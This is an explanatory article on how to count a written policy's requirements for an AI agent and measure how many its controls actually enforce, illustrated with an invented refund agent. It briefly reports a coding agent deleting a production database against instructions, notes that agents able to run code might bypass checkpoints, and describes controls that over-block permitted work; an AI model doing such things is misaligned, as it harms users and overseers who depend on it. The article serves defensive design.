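# Measuring How Much of a Written Policy an AI Agent's Controls Enforce

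## What it means for a control to enforce a policy

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task by choosing actions, such as looking up a record or issuing a payment. It performs each action by calling a tool, which is ordinary software that developers have connected to the model. The model picks the tools, their order and their inputs during the task, so two runs of the same task can go differently. Organisations that deploy agents write policies that state what the agent must, may and must not do. A requirement is one demand in a policy that someone can check on its own. Engineers build controls, which are mechanisms outside the model that check, block, change or escalate the agent's actions.

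Some requirements have no working control. The organisation may know this and accept the risk. In a silent gap, which is worse, people wrongly believe that a control enforces the requirement, and no error or alert shows that it doesn't. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, describes a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Baracaldo attributes the loss to relying on an instruction where security engineers would normally have used an access-control rule that the agent could not bypass.

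### A refund agent and its policy

In an invented example, an online shop runs an agent that chats with customers, looks up their orders and pays refunds. The shop has written eight requirements for the agent and holds the following beliefs about its controls.

| | Requirement | What the shop believes it has |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Refund only the verified account owner | A deterministic control |
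| R2 | Refunds above $200 need a supervisor's approval | A deterministic control |
| R3 | No refund more than 30 days after delivery | A deterministic control |
| R4 | One refund per order | A deterministic control |
| R5 | Never disclose a customer's personal data to anyone else | A deterministic control |
| R6 | Do not offer compensation unless the customer asks | An instruction in the prompt |
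| R7 | Give the reason for every refusal | Nothing |
| R8 | Be courteous | An instruction in the prompt |

A deterministic control always gives the same decision for the same request in the same circumstances. The right-hand column contains a belief that nobody has tested yet.

The requirements are ordinary. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, use "refunds above $50 require approval" as their example of a commercial constraint, and note that an attack or an honest mistake can break it. R6 closely follows a rule in τ²-Bench, a set of test tasks for customer-service agents. Hong and colleagues say code cannot enforce that rule as written, because something has to interpret what counts as an explicit request. A developer could write code that blocks the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but that rule is weaker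 than the one in the policy.

### From intention to behaviour

R2 starts with somebody in the finance department who wants a second person to look at large payouts. The written policy expresses that intention as a sentence about refunds above $200. An engineer turns the sentence into a formal rule, perhaps one that refuses a call to the refund tool if the amount exceeds 200 and the system holds no supervisor's approval. The rule then has to run as code that receives the refund call before the payment system does. The last stage is behaviour, which is whatever the agent and the control together do with a real customer.

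The middle of this chain is familiar from access control, the field concerned with who may do what to which data. The US standards agency NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, which covers attribute-based access control, describes organisations translating "natural language policies" into "digital policies", meaning rules that compile directly into machine-executable form. A policy decision point then computes the decision on each request, and a policy enforcement point carries it out. The two can be on different machines, and a correct decision has no effect if the request takes a route that doesn't include the enforcement point.

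Part of a policy's intent can be lost at each step between intention and enforcement, and some of it may never be written down. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents and found that 61% stated no requirement; their designers expected the agent to follow unwritten norms. Later steps cannot restore what the written policy leaves out. *PolicyBank* (2026) points out that runtime enforcement frameworks are designed on the assumption that the specification is complete and correct, and that they enforce it as written even where it has gaps.

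Written policies are often hard to turn into formal rules. NIST warns that natural-language policies may be ambiguous and so difficult to encode. Often the text is clear enough to a colleague but lacks facts that a machine needs. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for coding agents. Of 1,127 policies whose observance would be visible in a computer's actions, 73.6% depended on context that the text did not give. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" does not name the test command, so a control has no specific command to look for.

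*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes that a translation is correct when the written source and the formal rule agree on every authorisation decision, in every state the deployment can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous at every level. In practice, developers commonly have a language model do the translation and do not validate the result. This step deserves particular suspicion because a mistranslated rule runs without error and returns decisions that look like any others.

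*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) uses the term policy drift for a divergence between documented obligations and deployed configurations. For example, the rule in the repository may be correct while the production system still runs an older version. The control also needs mediation, which means that every action a requirement governs passes through it.

The last link, between the control and observed behaviour, is hard to interpret because customers see the combined effect of a model and its controls. A record without violations does not show which of them was responsible. Such a record can also result from over-blocking, which means refusing actions that the policy permits. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) observe in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that a system that blocks every task has no violations but does no useful work.

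### Kinds of control

Controls differ most in the information they use. Kaptein and colleagues write a policy as a function π(A, P, s\*, Σ), where A is the agent's identity, P the steps it has taken, s\* the action it proposes next, and Σ the facts the organisation keeps across all its agents. The function returns the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy.

Role-based permission, the crudest version, uses only A and the type of action. It returns 0 if the tool is on the agent's list and 1 if not. This is real enforcement, but an agent allowed to both read a database and send email can still leak the database. Role-based permission is useless for R2, because the agent must have the refund tool and only the amount matters.

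A finer permission check therefore tests the content of the call. In an airline example from Hong and colleagues, code checks whether the user owns the ticket before the cancellation tool runs, and rejects the call if they don't. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses small Python tests like this to check the tool's inputs and the state of the database. R1 to R4 all look suited to such tests.

A schema constraint fixes the form of the model's output. The airline system would reject anything except a message to the user or a tool call in the declared format. A schema can require a refund amount to be a number, but it can't ensure that the number is correct.

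Information-flow rules use the history P. The system labels data and passes each label on to whatever the data reaches. In ActPlane, the enforcement system that Zheng and colleagues built, a process that reads a file of secret keys acquires that file's label. If the process later tries to connect to an outside address, a rule about the label can block the connection, even though neither step is suspicious alone. In the refund policy, R5 most resembles this kind of rule, since disclosure depends on where data came from as well as where it is going.

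An operating-system restriction works below the tools, on files, processes and network connections. A check on tool calls will miss a forbidden command inside a script that the agent wrote earlier, but an operating-system restriction can catch it because the operating system has to execute the command. Zheng and colleagues replayed 190 recorded work sessions against several systems. ActPlane, which enforces rules in the operating system's kernel, detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34% to 40% for three systems that examined tool calls. But delivery dates aren't represented at the operating-system level. For an agent that only calls a shop's own tools and cannot run code, these restrictions protect the surrounding system more than they enforce the refund policy.

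Some controls rely on judgement. A model-based classifier is a second model that reads the proposed action and decides whether to allow it. Human approval leaves that decision to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two for a coding agent. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one approval request per session contained a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. They were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but ordinary users also approve 97% of requests.

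This matters for R2, which combines two kinds of control. Code can guarantee that no large refund goes out until a supervisor has clicked "approve", but not that the supervisor read the request.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a system as it runs. Basin and colleagues (2012) summarize these as the safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. A monitor can enforce such a property if it can halt the system just before the bad event. Most of the refund policy is of this kind, but R7 requires the agent to give the customer a reason, and halting the agent does not do that. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) recounts how later researchers widened the class of enforceable policies with monitors that can also suppress and insert actions. A fixed message that the software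 sends after each refusal would be a modest example of insertion, so the shop could have built a control for R7 but did not.

### Instructions in a prompt

R6 and R8 rely on the prompt, which is the text given to the model as its instructions. A prompt does not count as even a weak case of the policy function in Kaptein and colleagues' scheme, because it does not evaluate actions. It makes some actions less likely, but if the model proposes a forbidden one anyway, nothing stops it. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. People are tempted to use it because they can put any requirement into a prompt with almost no effort.

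Putting a policy in an agent's prompt reduces violations, but how well agents comply varies greatly by model. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding the policy to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, but the rate for individual models ranged from 25% to 85%. Part of the difficulty was that the rules depended on facts the models did not have. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports that overall compliance with a stated rule ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending only on the model.

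The wording of a rule also affects how often an agent follows it. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a single rule in the instruction files of 86 coding tasks. The rule, phrased four ways, told the agent to put a marker comment in every function it added or changed. Depending on the phrasing, compliance ranged from 64.2% to 78.0% for Claude Opus 5 and from 17.3% to 71.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. Conditional phrasing ("if you add or modify...") did worse than a direct order for both models, and a prohibition did worst for Sonnet 5. R6 is a conditional prohibition. The study tested only one rule about code comments, with one wording per style, so it is weak evidence of how a refund agent would treat R6, but it gives no reason to assume the agent would follow it reliably.

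Better models violate fewer requirements. When Hong and colleagues put the requirements only in the prompt, the older GPT-4o violated at least one code-enforceable requirement in 52% of airline tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 20%. Both models are now out of date, and current ones may well do better. Across all the study's tests, the rate ranged from 20% to 78% and was highest where simulated users tried to provoke a violation. With checks in code, the rate was zero because the code rejected every offending call. The checks did not reduce the agents' success at their tasks, and in some tests success rose, apparently because a rejected call came back with an explanation and the agent tried something else.

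Rules are still useful in prompts when a control enforces them, because an agent that knows the rule can often choose a permitted action without first trying one that the control blocks.

### Enforced and complied with

A control *enforces* a requirement when it stops actions that would violate the requirement, even if the model attempts them. An agent *complies with* a requirement when no violation occurs, whatever the reason.

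Suppose that in March the refund agent pays no refunds after the 30-day limit. It has complied with R3. The control may have rejected a dozen late refunds, the model may have turned down every late request before it reached the control, or no customer may have asked late. The payment records look the same in each case. But if the control can't reject late refunds, the agent may start paying them when the shop switches to another model, somebody edits the prompt, or a customer argues persuasively.

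*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between retrieving a policy and following it. In one test, a customer asks a support agent for a refund, but company policy prescribes a different first remedy. The agent retrieved the current policy in every trial under two of the set-ups and in 29 of 30 under another. But the software did not enforce the order of remedies, so whether the agent followed it still depended on the model.

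A control can exist and still leave compliance voluntary, which is Kaptein and colleagues' term for an arrangement in which the agent chooses whether to consult the policy engine. Compliance is enforced only if every action must pass through the engine before it can execute. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, where "hooks" are commands that run at fixed points whether or not the model would have chosen to run them. A control must also act before the violation happens. A monitor that reads the logs afterwards may find a late refund and raise a useful alarm, but it has not enforced R3, because the money has already been paid out.

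Enforcement always depends on an assumption about the agent's surroundings. Kaptein and colleagues concede, for example, that an agent able to write and run code might find a way around the checkpoint. The word "enforced" also suits a deterministic check better than a classifier or a tired supervisor. When a control stops 89% of dangerous commands in one study, reporting that rate is more informative than calling the policy enforced.

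The shop's belief about R1 to R5 concerns enforcement, so a quiet month does little to support it. Software engineers have established ways to check such a belief. Traceability links each requirement to the rule, code or test that serves it, and shows which requirements have none. Test coverage measures how much of a control the tests have exercised. Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. An engineer deliberately puts a small fault into a copy of the control, such as changing the 30 in R3's rule to 300, and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, they were never checking the limit.

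## Turning a written policy into a list of requirements that can be counted

Traceability, test coverage and mutation testing all start from a list of requirements. A claim such as "controls enforce 80% of the policy" also needs one, because the percentage is a share of the requirements on the list. Careful people can make very different lists from the same policy.

The 167-line airline policy in τ²-Bench tells a customer-service agent how to book, change and cancel flights and when to pay compensation. Hong and colleagues treated each of its 120 sentences as a candidate requirement, removed those that demanded nothing the agent could do, and judged that code could enforce 42 of the remaining 51. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, split the same policy by hand into 43 requirements. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote the part that tools can enforce as 14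 formal rules. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a language model compiled the policy into 16 rules for refusing tool calls.

These people counted different things. A rule is a unit of code that can contain many conditions. The 14 airline rules that Sankar and colleagues wrote fill 288 lines, while their 17 retail rules fill 97. A coverage figure means little unless the reader knows which list is its denominator.

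### Policies with nothing to count

A policy's requirements can be counted only if they are specific enough to check. Of the 80 benchmarks Hong and colleagues examined, 61% stated no requirements and another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Five more benchmarks gave too little information to classify. The remaining seven, or 9%, had rules specific enough to check against an agent's actions, and two of those seven wrote their rules for single tasks.

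The five benchmarks with general rules were all for agents with a narrow job, such as serving airline customers or operating a car's controls. This makes sense because an engineer can go through a short list of tools and ask what the agent must not do with each. But 20 of the 25 benchmarks for narrow agents had none. Hong and colleagues caution that benchmarks may reflect researchers' interests more than companies' concerns, so the percentages are weak evidence about company policies.

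An organisation with a vague policy might try to derive requirements from examples of good and bad behaviour. Hong and colleagues planned to do this for the 20 benchmarks and gave up. In one task from a benchmark for a sales-database agent, the agent was supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead was qualified. In another, it was supposed to answer an almost identical question, so no single requirement fits both tasks. Past support tickets probably contain similar contradictions, and only the people responsible for the policy can settle them.

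### Splitting sentences

NASA advises engineers to express only one thought in each requirement. IBM's *Compound requirement*, a help page for software that checks requirements, defines a compound requirement as one containing several statements, each verified in its own way. The software looks for words such as "and", "but" and "however". Checking whether the parts are verified separately is more useful, because a sentence without any of these words can still contain several demands. If one part can hold while another fails, each part needs its own entry in the list, which engineers call an atomic requirement.

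One of Kang and colleagues' 43 entries failed this test. It says that the airline charges for a cabin upgrade and gives a refund for a downgrade. A checklist written by a language model included the charge but not the refund, so they had to grade the entry "partial" when they compared the checklist with the policy. If they had split the entry in two, they could have graded the charge as present and the refund as missing.

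Alternative conditions, by contrast, belong in one entry because a customer needs to meet only one of them. The airline permits a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a model-written translation of this policy required a reason covered by insurance for every cancellation, so it wrongly blocked customers who qualified in another way.

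Repetition also affects the count. Kang and colleagues list "obtain the user id" three times, because the policy repeats it for booking, changing and cancelling, and they list helping the customer find a reservation number twice. Merging the repeats would reduce the 43 entries to 40. Keeping them separate is usually better if the operations use different tools, since a control can cover one tool and miss another. By contrast, the entry telling the agent to deny requests that are against the policy adds nothing to check, because any violation of it also violates another entry on the list.

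A language model can draft the list, but a person should check that the draft includes every requirement in the policy and that every item in the draft comes from the policy. Kang and colleagues audited a checklist that a second model had already reviewed. Of their 43 requirements, the checklist contained 34 exactly and 8 partially, and it omitted the rule against changing cabin after the customer has flown part of the trip. Two of its 48 items had no basis in the policy, and it also listed three free bags for some passengers who get four under the policy.

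### Removing what the agent cannot be asked to do

Documents written for agents contain a lot of background. Zheng and colleagues extracted 2,116 statements from the instruction files of their 64 software projects and found that 64% were policies, meaning that they required, forbade or set conditions on an action. The rest were descriptions, such as which programming language the project uses. The share of policies ranged from zero in one project to 97% in another, so the percentage of all statements that controls enforce would depend heavily on how much background each team had written.

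Hong and colleagues also removed descriptions and demands on the wider system that an agent cannot fulfil, such as a ban on storing personal data permanently. From a medical policy they had generated with language models, they also removed requirements that the agent's tools made impossible. They cut 69 of the 120 airline sentences and 31 of the 88 medical requirements, but none of the 18 sentences in a policy for an in-car assistant.

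A requirement removed from the agent's list may still bind the organisation. The ban on storing personal data, for instance, belongs on the list for whoever runs the database. Keeping every removed item in an appendix, with the reason for its removal, is safer because a reviewer can then check whether an inconvenient requirement was removed along with the descriptions.

Permissions are harder to classify. The airline policy lets customers change cabin without changing flights, and Kang and colleagues count this among their 43. An agent does not violate a permission by acting on it, but a control can block an action that the policy permits. Permissions therefore help detect over-blocking, and they should be counted separately from prohibitions and duties.

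### Marking what a control would have to observe

The next step is to record the information a control would need to decide each requirement. Kang and colleagues judged that the tool call alone was enough for 14 of their 43 requirements, such as the limit of five passengers per booking. Of the other 29, they classified 15 as depending on the conversation, 10 on something the agent has looked up, and 4 on both. They concluded that about two-thirds of the policy cannot be enforced by a check that uses only the tool call. Three of the 29 were borderline, and moving them to the first group would lower the share from 67% to 60%.

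This seems to clash with Hong and colleagues' finding that code could enforce 42 of the 51 airline requirements, or 82%. However, the two studies give the code access to different information. Hong and colleagues included checks that query the airline's database, as well as confirmation steps run by software instead of the model. If a control could look up reservations itself, it could also enforce the ten lookup requirements in Kang and colleagues' catalogue, bringing the total to 24 of 43. Because connecting a control to a database can change which requirements it can enforce, it is better to record the data each requirement needs than to label it "enforceable" or "not enforceable".

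Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, Kang and colleagues say a check can tell from the call alone whether the agent is compensating someone for an unlisted reason, but a call that issues a voucher need not state the real reason. They invite readers to propose different classifications and report that changing any single one would not overturn the majority.

Hong and colleagues called a requirement enforceable if at least one of six kinds of mechanism could plausibly enforce it. Most of these are already described, but the six also include response templates, which replace the model's wording with a fixed message.

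| Policy | Candidates | Within the agent's scope | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service (τ²-Bench) | 120 | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car assistant (CAR-bench) | 18 | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | 88 | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks were enough for 95% of the 93 enforceable requirements. The most common check tested a tool call's inputs, and it alone covered 81% of the enforceable airline requirements and 47% of the medical ones. Only five requirements, all medical, needed a control that tracks the order of events or the movement of data.

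The 74% is pooled across policies, and the medical policy supplies nearly half of the denominator. The share rises to 86% (59 of 69) without that policy, and falls to 41% if all 226 candidates are counted. Hong and colleagues warn that the medical policy is synthetic and may not resemble what a hospital would write. They also assigned the labels by hand, and their judgement of what code can do depends on their own skill. They regard the 74% as a lower bound because other mechanisms may exist, but they built checks for only 23 of the 34 enforceable medical requirements.

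The requirements that they thought code could not enforce fell into four groups:

- Requirements about manner, such as keeping a neutral tone.
- Bans on fabricated information.
- Requirements to follow set steps, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip details.
- Requirements that call for common sense, such as the airline's version of R6.

Rewriting a requirement can sometimes move it out of these groups. For example, a developer could enforce the order of questions by dividing the agent into stages. But if the new wording is weaker, the list should keep both versions, because the code enforces only the new one.

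Zheng and colleagues sorted their 1,361 policies for coding agents in a similar way, placing each in the first category that fitted.

| What a control must observe | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only reasoning, communication or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one keyword to another in the code |
| A single event | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
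| Several events | 16% | Run the tests before committing |

The single-event and several-event groups contain the 607 policies that an operating system can enforce. Those 607 are 29% of all statements, 45% of policies, and 54% of the policies where compliance would be visible in the computer's actions. A language model also wrote a rule that compiled for each one, so someone could report 100%. All four percentages are correct, but a reader who saw only one could get a very different impression of the project.

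Each requirement also needs a note of where any missing details will come from. Only 26.4% of the visible policies include every detail. 64.2% depend on facts about the project, and 9.4% depend on the current task, such as whether the user has approved an update. Policies about several events need outside facts most often, in 95% of cases. To produce these figures, language models extracted and labelled statements from popular coding projects. People confirmed the labels in a sample of 100, which supports the broad proportions more than the exact percentages.

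### Finding requirements nobody wrote down

The steps above can only find demands that are already in the policy. To look for missing ones, safety engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method applied in fields such as aviation to identify harm caused by interactions between parts of a system, even when those parts work as designed.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues. Every tool worked correctly, and a developer could easily have overlooked the need for a rule against this disclosure.

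The analyst first identifies the people affected, here the user and the other people at the meeting, and what each of them values. The user values privacy, and the others want to hear about changes in time. The corresponding losses are a leak and a late notice. The analyst then looks for behaviour that could cause each loss, decides which losses are serious enough to address, and writes requirements to prevent them. Doshi and colleagues arrive at two requirements. Notification emails must contain only essential details unless the user authorises more, and the agent must promptly tell everyone invited about a change.

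STPA also has a checklist for finding dangerous behaviour. The analyst lists the control actions, the commands one part of a system gives to another, and asks how each could go wrong. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives four possibilities: the action does not happen, it happens and causes harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time.

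Asking these questions about refund payments reveals gaps in the shop's policy. The agent violates none of R1 to R8 if it never pays a refund that the customer is owed. No requirement forbids refunding more than the customer paid, although R2 might send such a payment to a supervisor. The agent could also pay before the returned goods arrive without violating any requirement. The question about duration does not obviously apply to a single payment.

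The number of candidates grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions, which can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios that might lead to them. The 80 comes from asking four questions about each of the 20 actions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six questions, which would give up to 120 unsafe actions for the same system. The paper also found language models effective at working through the checklist, so producing a long list now takes little effort, though sorting it still takes a lot.

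Hong and colleagues needed a policy for MedAgentBench, whose designers had not written one. A language model first wrote 50 requirements from a description of the assistant and its tools, and an automated STPA tool then produced 5,138 more. The researchers randomly sampled 205 of these (4%), grouped them by similarity into ten clusters, and had a model consolidate the clusters into 77 requirements. They then picked 20 of the 77 at random. Many of these contained several demands, so the researchers split them up, which gave 43 requirements. Removing duplicates left 38, and adding the original 50 gave the 88 in the table.

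Hong and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of plausible requirements code could enforce, and random sampling kept their own preferences from influencing which requirements they chose. A hospital could not build its policy this way, because the first draw discarded 96% of the candidates without anyone judging how serious they were, and the second discarded about three-quarters of the rest. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they used no expert judgement. In Doshi and colleagues' version, somebody decides which losses matter.

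Even a well-chosen candidate requirement is only a proposal until the people responsible for the policy adopt it. If an analyst adds proposals straight to the list, the measured coverage of the written policy falls even though no control has changed. It is clearer to count proposals separately until those people accept or reject them.

### Counting the refund policy

The shop's eight requirements contain no descriptions to remove, but R5 needs splitting. Suppose the agent can disclose a customer's data in a chat reply, in a confirmation email, or in the note attached to a refund. A control on the emails wouldn't cover the other two, so R5 becomes three entries and the list grows to ten.

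| Requirement | Information a control would need |
|---|---|
| R1 Verified owner | Who has passed verification, and who owns the order |
| R2 Approval above $200 | The amount, and any supervisor's approval |
| R3 30-day limit | The delivery date and today's date |
| R4 One refund per order | Earlier refunds on the order |
| R5a Personal data in chat | The reply, who is reading it, and whose data it contains |
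| R5b Personal data in emails | The email, its recipient, and whose data it contains |
| R5c Personal data in refund notes | The note, who receives the refund, and whose data it contains |
| R6 No unprompted compensation | Whether the customer asked |
| R7 Reasons for refusals | Whether each refusal came with a reason |
| R8 Courtesy | The tone of every reply |

Someone else might reasonably split R1 as well and count eleven requirements, since a customer may pass verification and still not own the order. The shop keeps R1 as one requirement because both facts concern the same refund call, and it records that decision beside the list.

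A check with access only to the tool call could not fully decide any of the ten requirements. Even R2 needs a record of the approval. Code can look up the records for R1 to R4, but checking R6 to R8 requires reading the conversation.

The shop believed it had deterministic controls for five of its eight requirements, or 63%. On the longer list, the figure is 70% if the control for R5 covers all three channels, and 50% if it covers only email. If the shop had instead dropped R8 from the original list because code cannot enforce courtesy, the figure would have been 71%. The shop should therefore settle its list, including the splits and exclusions, before counting controls.

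## Requirements that can be read in more than one way

People can still disagree about what some of the shop's ten requirements mean. An engineer who builds a control has to choose one reading, often without noticing another. The control then applies that reading to every customer and will probably pass the engineer's own tests.

### Why reviewers disagree

A requirement is vague if it has borderline cases. For example, R8 requires the agent to be courteous. Most people would agree that a warm apology is courteous and an insult is discourteous, but a curt reply could count as either, and more facts about the reply wouldn't settle which.

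A requirement is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. R3 forbids refunds more than 30 days after delivery. If an order arrives in two parcels a week apart, "delivery" could mean the arrival of the first parcel or the second. Either meaning gives a definite answer, so somebody only has to choose one.

Ambiguous grammar can create a permission that nobody intended. In *TEXT2NGAC*, Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate written access policies into formal permissions. One policy told health workers to enter a patient's ID number "and then enter or edit demographic information". The model applied "edit" to the ID number as well, so its output allowed health workers to change the number. A consistency check caught the mistake only because that permission contradicted another sentence in the policy, which forbade editing the number.

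Two requirements conflict if the agent cannot satisfy both. Suppose a supervisor refuses a $300 refund because another customer at the same address has committed refund fraud. R7 requires the agent to give the reason, but R5 forbids it from disclosing the other customer's data. Both requirements are clear enough here, but the shop has to decide which takes priority.

Finally, the right decision may depend on context that a control or reviewer cannot see. Kang and colleagues prove that if the same tool call is permitted after one conversation and forbidden after another, a check that reads only the call must be wrong at least once, because it gives the same answer both times. They also hid the conversation from a model checking an airline agent's calls. The model then let through no changes in 104 runs where the agent was supposed to make one. With the conversation visible, 26% of those runs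 succeeded.

The cause of an enforcement gap matters because different causes need different remedies. A clearer definition can resolve an ambiguity, but it doesn't give a control access to the conversation.

### Measuring the disagreement

The usual way to measure disagreement is to have several people label the same actions independently. Raw agreement is misleading, since two people who labelled at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two reviewers:

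κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of actions on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random but kept their own rate of saying "violation". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two reviewers at the shop judge 50 of the agent's compensation offers against R6. Both say "violation" on 15 and both say "fine" on 25. They disagree on the other 10, with each reviewer saying "violation" on five, so each says "violation" 20 times and "fine" 30 times in total. Observed agreement is 40/50, or 0.80. By chance, both would say "violation" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and "fine" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

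If the same reviewer had said "violation" in all ten disputed cases, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.60, almost the same as with an even split. But the one-sided pattern suggests that the reviewers read R6 differently, whereas an even split suggests that both are unsure where the boundary lies. The shop can only tell which pattern it has by looking at the ten cases.

Kappa also can't identify which reading the policy's writers intended. If both reviewers misunderstand R6 in the same way, they will agree perfectly. If kappa is low, at least one of them has the wrong reading on some cases, but kappa doesn't show which reviewer. The same is true when the reviewers are language models. Kang and colleagues warn that agreement between the model that wrote their checklist and the one that reviewed it is not independent validation.

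Rare violations cause a different problem, because they can make kappa low even when reviewers usually agree. Suppose two reviewers both say "violation" on 1 action and "fine" on 39, and disagree on another ten, with each calling five of those violations. They agree 80% of the time, but kappa is only about 0.05. Habib and colleagues had a second person sort 724 policy sentences into four types. Kappa was 0.84 overall, but for obligations, the rules under which an event triggers an automatic response, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.79 across four documents. The lowest value came from a document with only six obligations. Kappa is therefore worth calculating for each requirement and publishing with the raw counts.

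Reviewers should probably have a third label, "depends". In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models which of two values mattered more. When the models could answer "depends" or "equal preference", they did so 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Tests that force a choice hide that indecision. The study concerns models' own preferences, so it is only an analogy for people labelling actions. When the models had the same options in concrete dilemmas, many used them so often that too few other answers remained to rank their values reliably. A reviewer who answers "depends" should therefore have to say what it depends on.

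### Stress-testing a specification

AI developers have the same difficulty with model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for weak points in these documents by writing requests that put two good principles in conflict.

The researchers began with 3,307 values that an earlier study had identified in conversations with Claude. They drew 150,000 random pairs, and for each pair, language models wrote a request that forced a trade-off between the two values. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers then added versions in which the user leans towards one of the values, bringing the total to more than 410,000 scenarios.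 They kept about 300,000 that differed enough from one another.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the requests. Another model scored how strongly each response favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores, using whichever value gave the larger figure. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

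The researchers next tested whether disagreement points to faults in a specification, using five OpenAI models and OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025. Three models from different companies judged each response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the majority verdict counted. A response was flagged if the verdict was non-compliant or ambiguous. If the five models respond in very different ways and the judges flag every response, perhaps no response could have satisfied the specification.

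| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | At least one of five models flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five OpenAI models tested were flagged in 0.7% of scenarios where their disagreement was low and 9.7% where it was high. Disagreement is therefore a good guide to where to look first, but much weaker proof of a fault in the rules, because at least one model passed in about 90% of the high-disagreement scenarios. Flags on all five models are also only a proxy for such a fault, since all five can break a clear rule.

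The 9.7% figure also depends heavily on the judges. It rose to 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, was only 0.42 across all the judges. No judge was consistently the strictest.

The individual cases are better evidence of faults than the percentages. In some, two principles conflicted. The Model Spec told models to assume that users had good intentions and also restricted dangerous information, so if a risky request might have come from a genuine researcher, a model would break one principle by answering and the other by refusing. Other cases arose from ambiguous wording, such as whether factual accuracy covers omissions. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 judged the response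 compliant because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that omitting well-established theories violated the principle of factual accuracy.

Agreement among models doesn't show that a specification is free of problems either. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges flagged every refusal, because the Model Spec also required models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion.

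Zhang and colleagues compare their method with SpecEval, an automated audit of models against their developers' specifications. SpecEval generates requests designed to make a model violate one principle at a time, but Zhang and colleagues argue that many violations come from conflicts between principles. They also mention work by Luxi He and colleagues, who propose reducing ambiguity in AI specifications with canons like those lawyers use to interpret statutes. Under one familiar canon, a specific provision overrides a general one. This would not help much with the conflict between R5 and R7, because R7 is more specific about refusals and R5 is more specific about personal data, so the shop would do better to write down which requirement takes precedence.

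### When a control fixes one reading

Kang and colleagues built PolicyGuard, which has a second model check the conversation before an agent's tool call changes anything. The airline policy in their tests requires an explicit "yes" from the customer first. In one task, the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the checking model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, blocked the call because the reply was not the literal word "yes". The agent completed this task in all four trials without PolicyGuard, but in only one with it. In another task, the checking model required the agent to offer insurance again, with its cost and benefits, to a customer who had already declined it, and the number of successful trials fell from four to two.

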